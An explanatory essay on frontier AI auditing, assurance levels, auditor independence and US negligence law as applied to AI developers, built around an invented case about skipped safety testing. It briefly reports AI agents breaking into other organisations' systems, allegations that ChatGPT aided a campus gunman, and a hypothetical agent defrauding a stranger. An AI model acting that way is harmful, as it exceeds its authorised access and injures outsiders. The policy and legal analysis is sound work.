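The public will often see only a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, get the full text. Readers of the public version need to know what the auditor left out. Otherwise, as Desai points out, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

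Finally, someone has to follow up after an audit, because an opinion about a model can go out of date within days if the developer changes it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an assumption no longer holds. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the fastest-changing systems. In version B, the auditor would also have to check whether the next model got its full 21 days. The auditor can report that the developer is still skipping tests but cannot make the developer run them.

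### How sure an outsider can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* has nearly 50 authors, but only the lead author, Miles Brundage, necessarily endorses every claim in it. Brundage used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits. Several other authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, so they may gain from more demand for audits.

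The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column of this table applies them to a developer's claim that it tested a model for 21 days.

| Level | How the audit works | What an outsider could conclude about the 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system | The claim fits what the company showed the auditor |
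| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Records that the auditor examined support the claim |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | The claim is very probably true, even if some of the company's statements are not |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception | The company did not fake the records |

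Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice in early 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper calls for research and pilot projects to change that.

An outsider who suspects a company of lying can get only limited reassurance from an audit today. An audit may still be enough for many purposes. A hospital choosing between two models mostly needs protection against careless or exaggerated claims, which a good AAL-2 audit should often catch. But a government relying on a rival country's promise to stop training would need to rule out deliberate fraud.

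The levels also measure confidence in a finding, not its importance. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had followed a weak rule. A less certain audit that found the company's precautions inadequate might be much more useful to the people at risk.

### Outside reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for two kinds of outside review. One is a compliance audit of the company's procedures, which is due about once a year regardless of how dangerous Anthropic judges its models to be.

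A review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports goes further, because the reviewer examines whether the company's argument about the risk is sound. Anthropic's plan calls for such a review once the company meets the threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met that threshold, so it has some control over when it has to bring in a reviewer.

Anthropic also chooses the reviewers. When it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it would appoint people who knew AI safety research well and had no major conflicts of interest. It also said they would see the report with few or no redactions, though the public version can leave out more.

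METR's published review of Anthropic's August report shows what private access can add. Readers of the public version knew that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, but not whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.9. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, which showed that Anthropic's statement was accurate but that the true figure was within 2% of two.

METR could not say firmly whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. More access might not have settled this, since people can look at the same figures and disagree about how much of the acceleration came from automation. METR came closer to assessing adequacy when it concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it relied on its own judgement of the risk because no outside body had set a standard.

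### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here covers AI in general and follows Trump's preferred name for the technology. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX owns.

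The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
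2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all this, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the companies are committing to them regardless.

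Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), compared it to a constitution. But the accord gives nobody the power to enforce it. The administration announced no penalties, and a company that ignored the accord would not break any law. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. A company could still face a deception case, though, if it falsely told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

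The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the White House published deadlines that the companies and its AI task force had agreed on (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
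| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

The companies therefore must hire their auditors up to a month before they must settle the standards for the controls the auditors will check. That could be useful if the auditors help expose gaps early, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later check its own work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

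Auditors have to assess whether a company's controls work or, in The Straits Times' account, whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. Under either wording, they would mainly check the accuracy of the company's claims. If a company says that a filter blocks 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor can test the filter without having to judge whether 95% is enough. Once the companies have written their minimum standards, auditors could also check compliance with them.

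The passage about hacking comes closest to an adequacy standard, because it sets the same goal for all six companies. An auditor could reasonably refuse to approve controls that had let a model break into another company's network, even if the controls fully matched their design. The regular meetings might eventually produce more such standards, but the companies being audited would write them.

The developer in version C could probably pass this kind of audit. If its only control was a panel of experts who had to approve each release, the auditor could confirm that the panel met, saw the results and approved the model. The four layers would not require the auditor to ask whether 14 days of testing had given the panel enough evidence to decide.

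Desai objects that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One could have a team of specialists work on site for months, while the other could pay a consultancy to read its policies.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually pick and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors, but it still let companies pay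 for their own audits.

Enron is one case, and its auditors might have failed even if someone else had paid them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate reports.

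Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Plants could replace auditors they disliked, so auditors had an incentive to report favourably even if their pay did not explicitly depend on it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

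The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from random assignment or repeated measurements. It would also be harder to repeat with AI. An engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and get a comparable number, but two experts who test the same model for dangerous abilities may disagree about what to test. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors, which frontier AI does not yet have.

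AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out 11 days before the accord. It calls for auditors to keep full editorial control, and for frontier companies not to own them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. These conditions would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work for Enron. But they would let a company choose its auditor and pay a flat fee, an arrangement that gave auditors in Gujarat a strong reason to please the client.

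Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors in either direction, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an official body, like the one Congress created after Enron, that could oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

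METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure to please developers, but METR still depends on them for access. If it publishes a harsh report, the next company might be less willing to cooperate. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends having several auditors inside each company, which would make it more awkward for a company to drop the one that disagreed with the others.

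### Suing the auditor

The threat of a lawsuit might also make auditors more careful. A developer can normally sue a careless auditor under their contract, although the contract may cap the damages. However, the developer may have been happy with a careless audit. Other people are more likely to want to sue, but they usually have no contract with the auditor.

American courts have long limited negligence claims by third parties when the loss is purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an accounting firm's careless audit of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue for negligence, because auditors might then face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many states now allow negligence claims by a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on its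 report. Auditors who commit fraud have much less protection.

Courts have been more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman said she had slipped in shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. Under a broader rule that many states follow, someone who does careless safety work for a company can be liable to an injured outsider if the work increased the danger, if they took over a duty that the company owed, or if somebody relied on the work.

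Suppose an auditor in version B, without looking at the logs, certified that the developer had completed 21 days of testing. A hospital then skipped its own checks because of the certificate, and the model gave advice that injured a patient. The patient would have a fairly good argument against the auditor. A stranger whom a malicious user attacked would have a harder case, because the stranger probably never saw the certificate. The stranger might have to show that the developer would have held back the model if the auditor had done its job. That seems unlikely in version B, since the developer already knew it had skipped a week.

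The agreed scope of an audit can matter as much as how carefully the auditor works. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, was auditing its quality system. In 2017 the EU's top court held that such a firm had no general duty to inspect the implants themselves or make surprise visits, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the rules. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeals court in Paris held that it had.

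Under the Securities Act of 1933, an expert who agrees to be named in a company's offering documents as having certified part of them can be liable to investors if that part is seriously misleading, unless the expert had reasonable grounds to believe it. Duball notes that Anthropic's published prospectus for a stock-market listing includes a warning about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a developer put an auditor's safety certificate in such a document with the auditor's consent, investors could perhaps sue the auditor over it, but people hurt by the model could not use this law.

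Liability for a catastrophe would bankrupt most auditors long before victims were fully compensated, so it would have to work mainly as a deterrent. But it could also deter auditors from judging whether a developer's rules are adequate. A report that a developer kept its 14-day rule is narrow and easy to defend, while a report that 14 days was enough could prove disastrously wrong. If both carry the same threat of lawsuits, auditors will prefer to check only compliance.

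Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. This would protect an auditor who judged adequacy carefully and turned out to be wrong, but not one who never opened the logs. Courts could apply that distinction only if the profession had agreed on what a careful AI audit involves, which it was still working out at the end of 2026.

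## Negligence and the reasonable developer

People hurt by a user of an AI model can sue its developer as well as the developer's auditor. To win a negligence claim against the developer, they have to establish that it owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by acting carelessly, that its carelessness caused their injury, and that negligence law compensates that kind of injury. They have to show that the facts they rely on are more likely true than not. The details differ between states because judges made most of this law case by case. Very few of those cases have involved AI.

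### Duty and the Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a student at Florida State University shot and killed two people on campus and seriously wounded five others. Vandana Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) blames OpenAI for the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT discussed earlier school shootings with the gunman, identified his guns from photographs, explained how to use them and told him when the student union was busiest. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that at least one survivor has also sued.

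Companies have a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for other people. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants rarely contest this duty. But companies usually have no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime, unless a special relationship creates that duty. In the best-known example, the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

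In response to one suit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a good answer to Joshi's claim that OpenAI's system should have passed the conversations to a human reviewer, who might have alerted the police. But she also argues that OpenAI designed a product that gave a dangerous man useful advice. Having no duty to warn doesn't answer that claim, because it concerns what the company itself did. Similarly, a gun shop that sells a rifle to a customer who has just described a murder plan cannot defend the sale by saying that it had no duty to call the police.

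Florida's supreme court has held that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied this rule in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let the negligence claim proceed because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the product. That ruling helps Joshi only to a degree, since the victim in *Garcia* was the user, whereas Chabba died because another person decided to shoot him. By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion.

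OpenAI may also have defences unrelated to how careful it was. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Joshi, a widow suing over the shooting, argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company. She also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over other people's content. She replies that OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers. Choi reports substantial doubts about whether the law covers AI-generated text.

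Joshi also argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent voluntarily took on a duty to protect the public when it adopted the mission of developing AI safely for "all of humanity". Courts do sometimes hold volunteers to what they undertake, but normally the undertaking is a specific task, like a volunteer lifeguard's. A mission statement does not specify what the company will do on a particular day. If courts treated it as a legal duty to everyone, companies could avoid the duty by deleting the statement.

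The lawsuits over another shooting test the duty to warn more directly. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's chats as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused. If this is true, it will be hard for OpenAI to argue that it didn't know about the danger.

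OpenAI denies that it had a duty to tell the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company told the court in December that it did not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that some safeguards worked, but also that OpenAI had many signs of trouble.

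A duty to report every alarming conversation would expose the private thoughts of many people who would never hurt anyone, and would overwhelm the police with false alarms. A duty to act only once trained staff have judged a threat credible would avoid most of these problems. But it would give companies a reason to employ fewer staff to review conversations, unless courts asked what a careful company would have noticed.

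### What a reasonable developer would do

Courts judge negligence by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, so good intentions are not enough. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man.

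The law expects more of experts. Choi suggests that courts might expect someone who builds AI models to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data to know as much as a high-school or college graduate. A developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common testing technique, though it would not have to adopt every idea in the latest research. If it knew of a danger its peers had missed, it would have to act on that knowledge.

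What other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that would probably have sent them into harbour. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling" might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

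The developers in versions B, C and D can point out that their 14 days of testing exceeded their peers' 10, but a jury could still find that 14 was too few. The custom of frontier developers is fairly weak evidence of what is safe, because there are only a handful of them and each hurries partly because the others do. One unusually careful company can also weaken the others' defence. A developer that regularly tests for 21 days shows that its competitors could do the same, just as the few tugs that carried radios helped to show that radios were practical.

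Juries can judge reasonableness more easily when experts broadly agree about good practice. Choi writes that long-standing efforts to define reasonable development of ordinary software have failed because programmers are sharply divided and have little evidence that any one approach is safer. Choi sees some hope for AI because commercial developers use similar methods and few people can build the largest models. But early official standards were vague. In its AI risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology left the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledged that experts did not agree on how to measure the risks.

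Choi therefore suggests that courts might treat AI developers more like doctors, whom they usually judge by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows a respected minority school of thought is not negligent just because most doctors disagree. Developers would have to explain their customs in court, and a company that did something no respectable developer would do could still lose.

Deferring to industry custom in this way would remove the protection that the *T.J. Hooper* decision provides. The developers that tested for 14 days would almost certainly win because their peers test for 10, even if testing for 10 days is reckless. Medical custom also deserves more deference than AI developers' custom. Doctors share a long training, answer to licensing boards and owe loyalty to their patients, while AI developers need no licence and often endanger strangers. A jury can also recognise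 that a company hardly tested at all, even when there is disagreement about the best way to test a model.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way for victims to get to a jury without first proving what good practice is. Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability law, a driver whose new car's steering fails on a straight road can often take the case to a jury without identifying the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence. The claimant would need no further evidence that the developer had been careless if a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect.

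Letting juries infer carelessness from a model's misbehaviour would help people who cannot see the developer's test records. But a car's steering rarely fails unless somebody made a mistake, whereas AI models sometimes misbehave even when their developers have taken every known precaution. A jury that always inferred carelessness would in effect impose strict liability. But the developer could still win by producing records of careful work, so the rule would mainly shift the burden to the company that holds the evidence. That seems fair, as long as judges make clear to juries that a careful developer is not liable.

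Joshi quotes Florida's attorney general, who said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person. This comparison with crime is hard to apply, because a person who answered the gunman's questions without realising what he planned would not be guilty of murder, and it is unclear what would count as a chatbot realising it.

### The Hand formula

In 1947 Hand offered a more exact test for carelessness. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand wrote that it depended on three quantities: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

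B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so lawyers who use the formula usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

Suppose another week of testing costs $6 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 1.0% to 0.6%. The expected saving is 0.004 × $2 billion, or $8 million. That is more than the week costs, so skipping it is careless under the formula.

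The calculation is the same for versions B, C and D of the invented case. In B and C, the developer stopped after 14 days, and a third week would have cost the same and protected the same people whether or not the company had a rule requiring it. Separately, a jury might treat the broken rule in version B as evidence of what a careful company would do. In version A, the developer tested for the third week, so a claimant would have to argue that it should have tested for a fourth, which would probably have found less.

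The example simplifies real cases by assuming that the harm is always the same size, that the company would fix whatever the tests found, that money can measure every injury, and that somebody knows the probabilities. A jury would not need exact probabilities, because the week is worth its cost if it cuts the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points ($6 million ÷ $2 billion). But one expert might estimate the reduction at 0.1 points and another at 0.7, and neither could prove the other wrong.

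Hand recognised the difficulty, writing two years later that the rule applied a quantitative test to things people cannot measure on a single scale. Judges seldom read the formula to juries, and normally ask them what a reasonable person would have done. In 2003 the legal scholar Richard Wright reviewed Hand's own opinions and argued that the formula had not really determined their outcomes. It may describe how lawyers organise an argument better than it describes how courts reach a verdict.

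Other critics object to the trade itself. If the extra week cost $9 million, the formula would allow the developer to skip it, even though the developer would keep the money and strangers would bear the risk. Defenders reply that people accept such trades all the time, and that a law requiring every possible precaution would stop most useful activities. Many jurors seem to side with the critics. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, published in 2000, mock jurors tended to give heavier punishments to companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the value of the lives it would save. Jurors might therefore punish a developer that wrote down the sum above and skipped the week, even if the week cost $9 million.

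It is also uncertain which costs to include. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. If a week's delay deprived users of $3 million worth of benefits, the total burden in the example would rise from $6 million to $9 million, and skipping the tests would no longer be careless. Counting such benefits is reasonable in principle, since a model that helps doctors find cancers is worth releasing promptly, but it gives every developer a reason to exaggerate how much users would lose from a delay.

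### Would another week have prevented the harm?

A claimant who proves carelessness still has to prove that it caused the injury. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

Out of 1,000 releases like the one in the example, 10 would end in the harm without the extra week and 6 would with it. The week would therefore prevent 4 of the 10 cases, or 40%. If the harm happens and the claimant has only these figures, the claimant loses, because it is more likely than not that the week would have made no difference.

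Carelessness depends on how many percentage points the precaution takes off the risk, but causation depends on what share of the risk it removes. Either can be present without the other, as these cases show. The week costs $6 million in each case.

| Effect of the week on the chance of harm | Expected saving | Careless to skip it? | Share of harms prevented | More likely than not to have prevented this one? |
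|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.0% to 0.6% | $8 million | Yes | 40% | No |
| From 1.0% to 0.4% | $12 million | Yes | 60% | Yes |
| From 0.1% to 0.04% | $1.2 million | No | 60% | Yes |

The claimant wins only in the middle row. In the first row, the developer could skip the week before every release, save $6 million each time and never pay for the disasters that result.

But claimants may have better evidence than averages. The model usually still exists, so experts could run the missing week of tests on it and see whether they find the danger. They would have to avoid looking only where they now know it lies. If a team that didn't know what had happened found the danger within a week, that would be much more persuasive than a figure of 40%.

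Courts also sometimes shift the burden of proof. California law required motel pools to have either a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither, and nobody saw how they died. The state's supreme court ruled that the motel had to prove that its failure did not cause the deaths, since a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant in version B or C could similarly argue that nobody knows what the third week of tests would have shown because the developer did not run them. But the motel had broken a safety statute, and courts might be reluctant to extend the rule to a developer that had not.

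Another possible solution is the doctrine of loss of chance, which courts developed mainly for medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The patient would probably have died anyway, but Washington's supreme court let the claim go ahead. Some states now award damages in proportion to the chance the patient lost.

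In the testing example, victims would recover 40% of their losses, or $800 million. A developer that skipped the week of testing would face a 1.0% chance of paying that, or $8 million per release on average. The week would have prevented this harm, so the developer would do better to spend the $6 million on it.

The loss-of-chance doctrine is unlikely to help many victims of AI soon. Several states reject it, including Florida, whose supreme court did so in 1984. States that accept it have mostly confined it to medicine, where patients pay doctors to protect their chances of recovery and large studies measure those chances. Nobody has comparable statistics on how often a week of safety tests prevents harm. If courts extended the doctrine to AI, experts would spend much of the trial disputing whether the tests had a 40% or a 4% chance of preventing the injury.

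### When a user does the harm

In every version of the invented case, a user does the harm, and the developer will say that the user alone is responsible. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and an injury, but it usually doesn't if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, if a hotel gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger steals from the guest, the hotel cannot escape liability by blaming the thief.

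Developers test whether their models will help with weapons and hacking because they know some users will ask, so they will find it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable. Choi notes that courts have sometimes found even malicious hijacking of a system foreseeable. A developer has a stronger argument if somebody else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently. Choi gives much less weight to the argument that the model itself was the unpredictable cause, because the developer is responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls.

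Even foreseeable misuse might have happened without the developer's help. Someone can learn how to load a shotgun in many other ways. Joshi says the gunman opened fire at about 11:57 a.m., within the period that ChatGPT's answer to him had given as the busiest. This is some evidence that he used the answer, though he could have guessed that a student union is busy at lunchtime. Joshi also calls ChatGPT a "substantial factor" in her husband's death, a phrase courts use when several causes combine. She might still have to show that her husband would have lived if OpenAI had been more careful.

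If she can show it, the gunman's much greater fault may not reduce what OpenAI owes. Florida usually divides damages by each party's share of the fault. But in 1997 its supreme court held that careless defendants could not reduce their share by blaming the gunman who had shot someone in a store's car park, because the law they relied on did not apply to intentional crimes. Florida has since changed the rule for property owners, but it is unclear whether the change covers companies like OpenAI.

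### Injuries that negligence law leaves out

Negligence law compensates people for injury, not for exposure to risk. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket but owes no damages. Likewise, a developer that skips a week of tests owes no damages if nobody is injured, however reckless it was.

Victims may also go uncompensated for real injuries. Courts readily award damages for the medical bills and lost wages that follow a bodily injury, but they often refuse when the only loss is money, as in claims against auditors. They are also cautious about emotional distress without physical harm. These limits could matter a great deal for AI agents. When agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the victims may have had to spend heavily on investigating and repairing the breach without anybody being hurt. Choi notes that some courts make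 exceptions, particularly for data breaches, but a victim cannot count on one.

Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. For example, a stranger whom an agent tricked out of their savings could sue the developer for negligence, but someone who lost money on an agent's honest error in a stock tip could not. This limit would keep the number of claims manageable, but two people who lost the same amount because of equally careless testing would get different treatment. Courts would also have to decide whether a break-in by an agent that misunderstood its instructions is closer to burglary or to entering the wrong building by mistake.

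Ramakrishnan thinks better doctrine would not be enough, because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new dangers and disclosing what they find. A developer that runs the third week of tests and finds something alarming creates evidence that a claimant can later use against it. The law usually deals with this problem by holding companies liable for what they should have known as well as what they knew. That works for familiar dangers, because outside experts can say that any careful developer would have tested for them. But if nobody outside the company has thought of a danger, a claimant will struggle to show that the developer should have looked for it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government, or neutral experts with legal powers, to make sure developers investigate such risks before anyone is hurt.

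## A company's own rules as evidence of negligence

In version B of the invented case, the obvious evidence for the people whom the user hurt is that the developer's own rule required 21 days of testing and the developer stopped after 14. Any juror can understand that, although experts may disagree about how long a careful developer would test a model. American courts disagree about whether jurors may see such a rule and what they may conclude from it. They have addressed these questions mostly in cases about ordinary accidents, such as falls in shops and cinemas.

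### Four approaches

In January 1998 Lottie Branham left a film at a Manhattan cinema to use the restroom. On her way back she tripped over a boy sitting in the dark aisle and broke her arm. To win her case against the cinema, she had to show that the boy had been there long enough for the staff to find and move him. A friend said he had been there for at least 30 minutes, and the cinema's policy was to check the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. But Branham had seen nobody in the aisle seven or eight minutes before she fell.

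In *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2006), New York's Appellate Division dismissed the claim, disregarding the friend's account because it contradicted Branham's. The judges held that a company's internal rules can be evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but that judges must exclude a rule that demands more than reasonable care, as they thought this one did. New York's highest court had taken the same view a year earlier in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, about an opera house's rule that staff should escort latecomers with flashlights. The highest court upheld the dismissal of Branham's claim in *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2007).

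Under this approach, a judge has to know how much care is reasonable before deciding whether a rule demands more. The judges in Branham's case did not explain how they knew. How much care a cinema should take may be common sense, but in a case against an AI developer, the main dispute is how much testing reasonable care requires, so a judge who excluded the 21-day rule would have decided much of the case before the jury heard it.

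In Texas, a claimant may need an expert to show that a company's own policy reflects reasonable care. Larry Fulgham was hauling a trailer owned by FFE when it broke loose on an exit ramp and overturned. He and his wife blamed loose and rusty bolts. FFE inspected its trailers every 60 days, although federal rules required only an annual inspection. In *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court held that this policy, "taken alone", did not establish what a reasonably prudent operator would do, and that the Fulghams needed an expert to establish it. The trial judge had excluded testimony from their expert, who thought 60 days was reasonable because FFE had chosen it.

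Florida courts let jurors see a company's rules but limit how they may use them. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), a boy had fallen in a school playground. The school's rules required a supervisor to keep every child in view at all times, and the boy's parents asked the judge to tell the jury that breaking this rule was evidence of negligence. The judge refused, and the Florida District Court of Appeal agreed. It relied on John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence. He distinguished between using a defendant's conduct as evidence and using it as the legal standard, and thought judges should admit it "with an express caution that it is merely evidential".

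A juror in version B who followed Wigmore could treat the developer's rule as evidence that two weeks of testing were too few, because the developer knew its own models well and thought three weeks necessary. But the juror could not conclude that the developer was careless simply because it broke its rule.

A claimant can lose even when a company broke its own safety policy. Discount Tire had a policy of not servicing tyres more than 10 years old, but it moved a customer's 14-year-old tyres to the front of his truck. Four months later one of them came apart, and he and his son died in the crash. His widow's own expert called the policy "above and beyond", according to a Bloomberg Law article by defence lawyers. Burns (2023) explains in *Policies Alone Fall Short* that a Florida appeal court reinstated the judgment against her because neither side's expert identified an industry standard that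 the company had violated. That seems harsh, since a company that refuses to service old tyres presumably does so because they are dangerous. A family suing an AI developer in Florida could lose for the same reason if experts could not agree on an industry standard for testing.

Massachusetts courts give a broken rule more weight. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway Co* (1904), a streetcar driver had not sounded his gong as the company's rules required. The judges reasoned that a company makes safety rules as part of its duty to be careful, so the rules are some evidence of what it thinks other people's safety requires. In *Esther Polonsky vs. Union Hospital* (1981), an appeal court called a hospital's rule about raising bed rails "in a sense, an expert opinion", so it didn't have to decide whether the patient needed expert testimony. Treating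 a company's rules as expert opinion could help people suing AI developers a great deal, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them.

The rule must also be meant to protect people like the victim. In *Lev v. Beverly Enters.-Mass., Inc.* (2010), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, a nursing home's chef drank at a restaurant where he met his supervisor, then hit a pedestrian while driving home. The pedestrian cited the employer's ban on drinking during company business. The court held that a broken policy matters only if the company already owed the victim a duty, and that this policy protected residents, staff and visitors rather than the general public. An AI safety framework that aims to protect the public would probably cover a stranger who sues, but a rule protecting children who use a chatbot would not.

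The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025) lets either side offer safety rules as evidence. The developer in version A could therefore show the jury its 21-day rule and prove that it had followed the rule.

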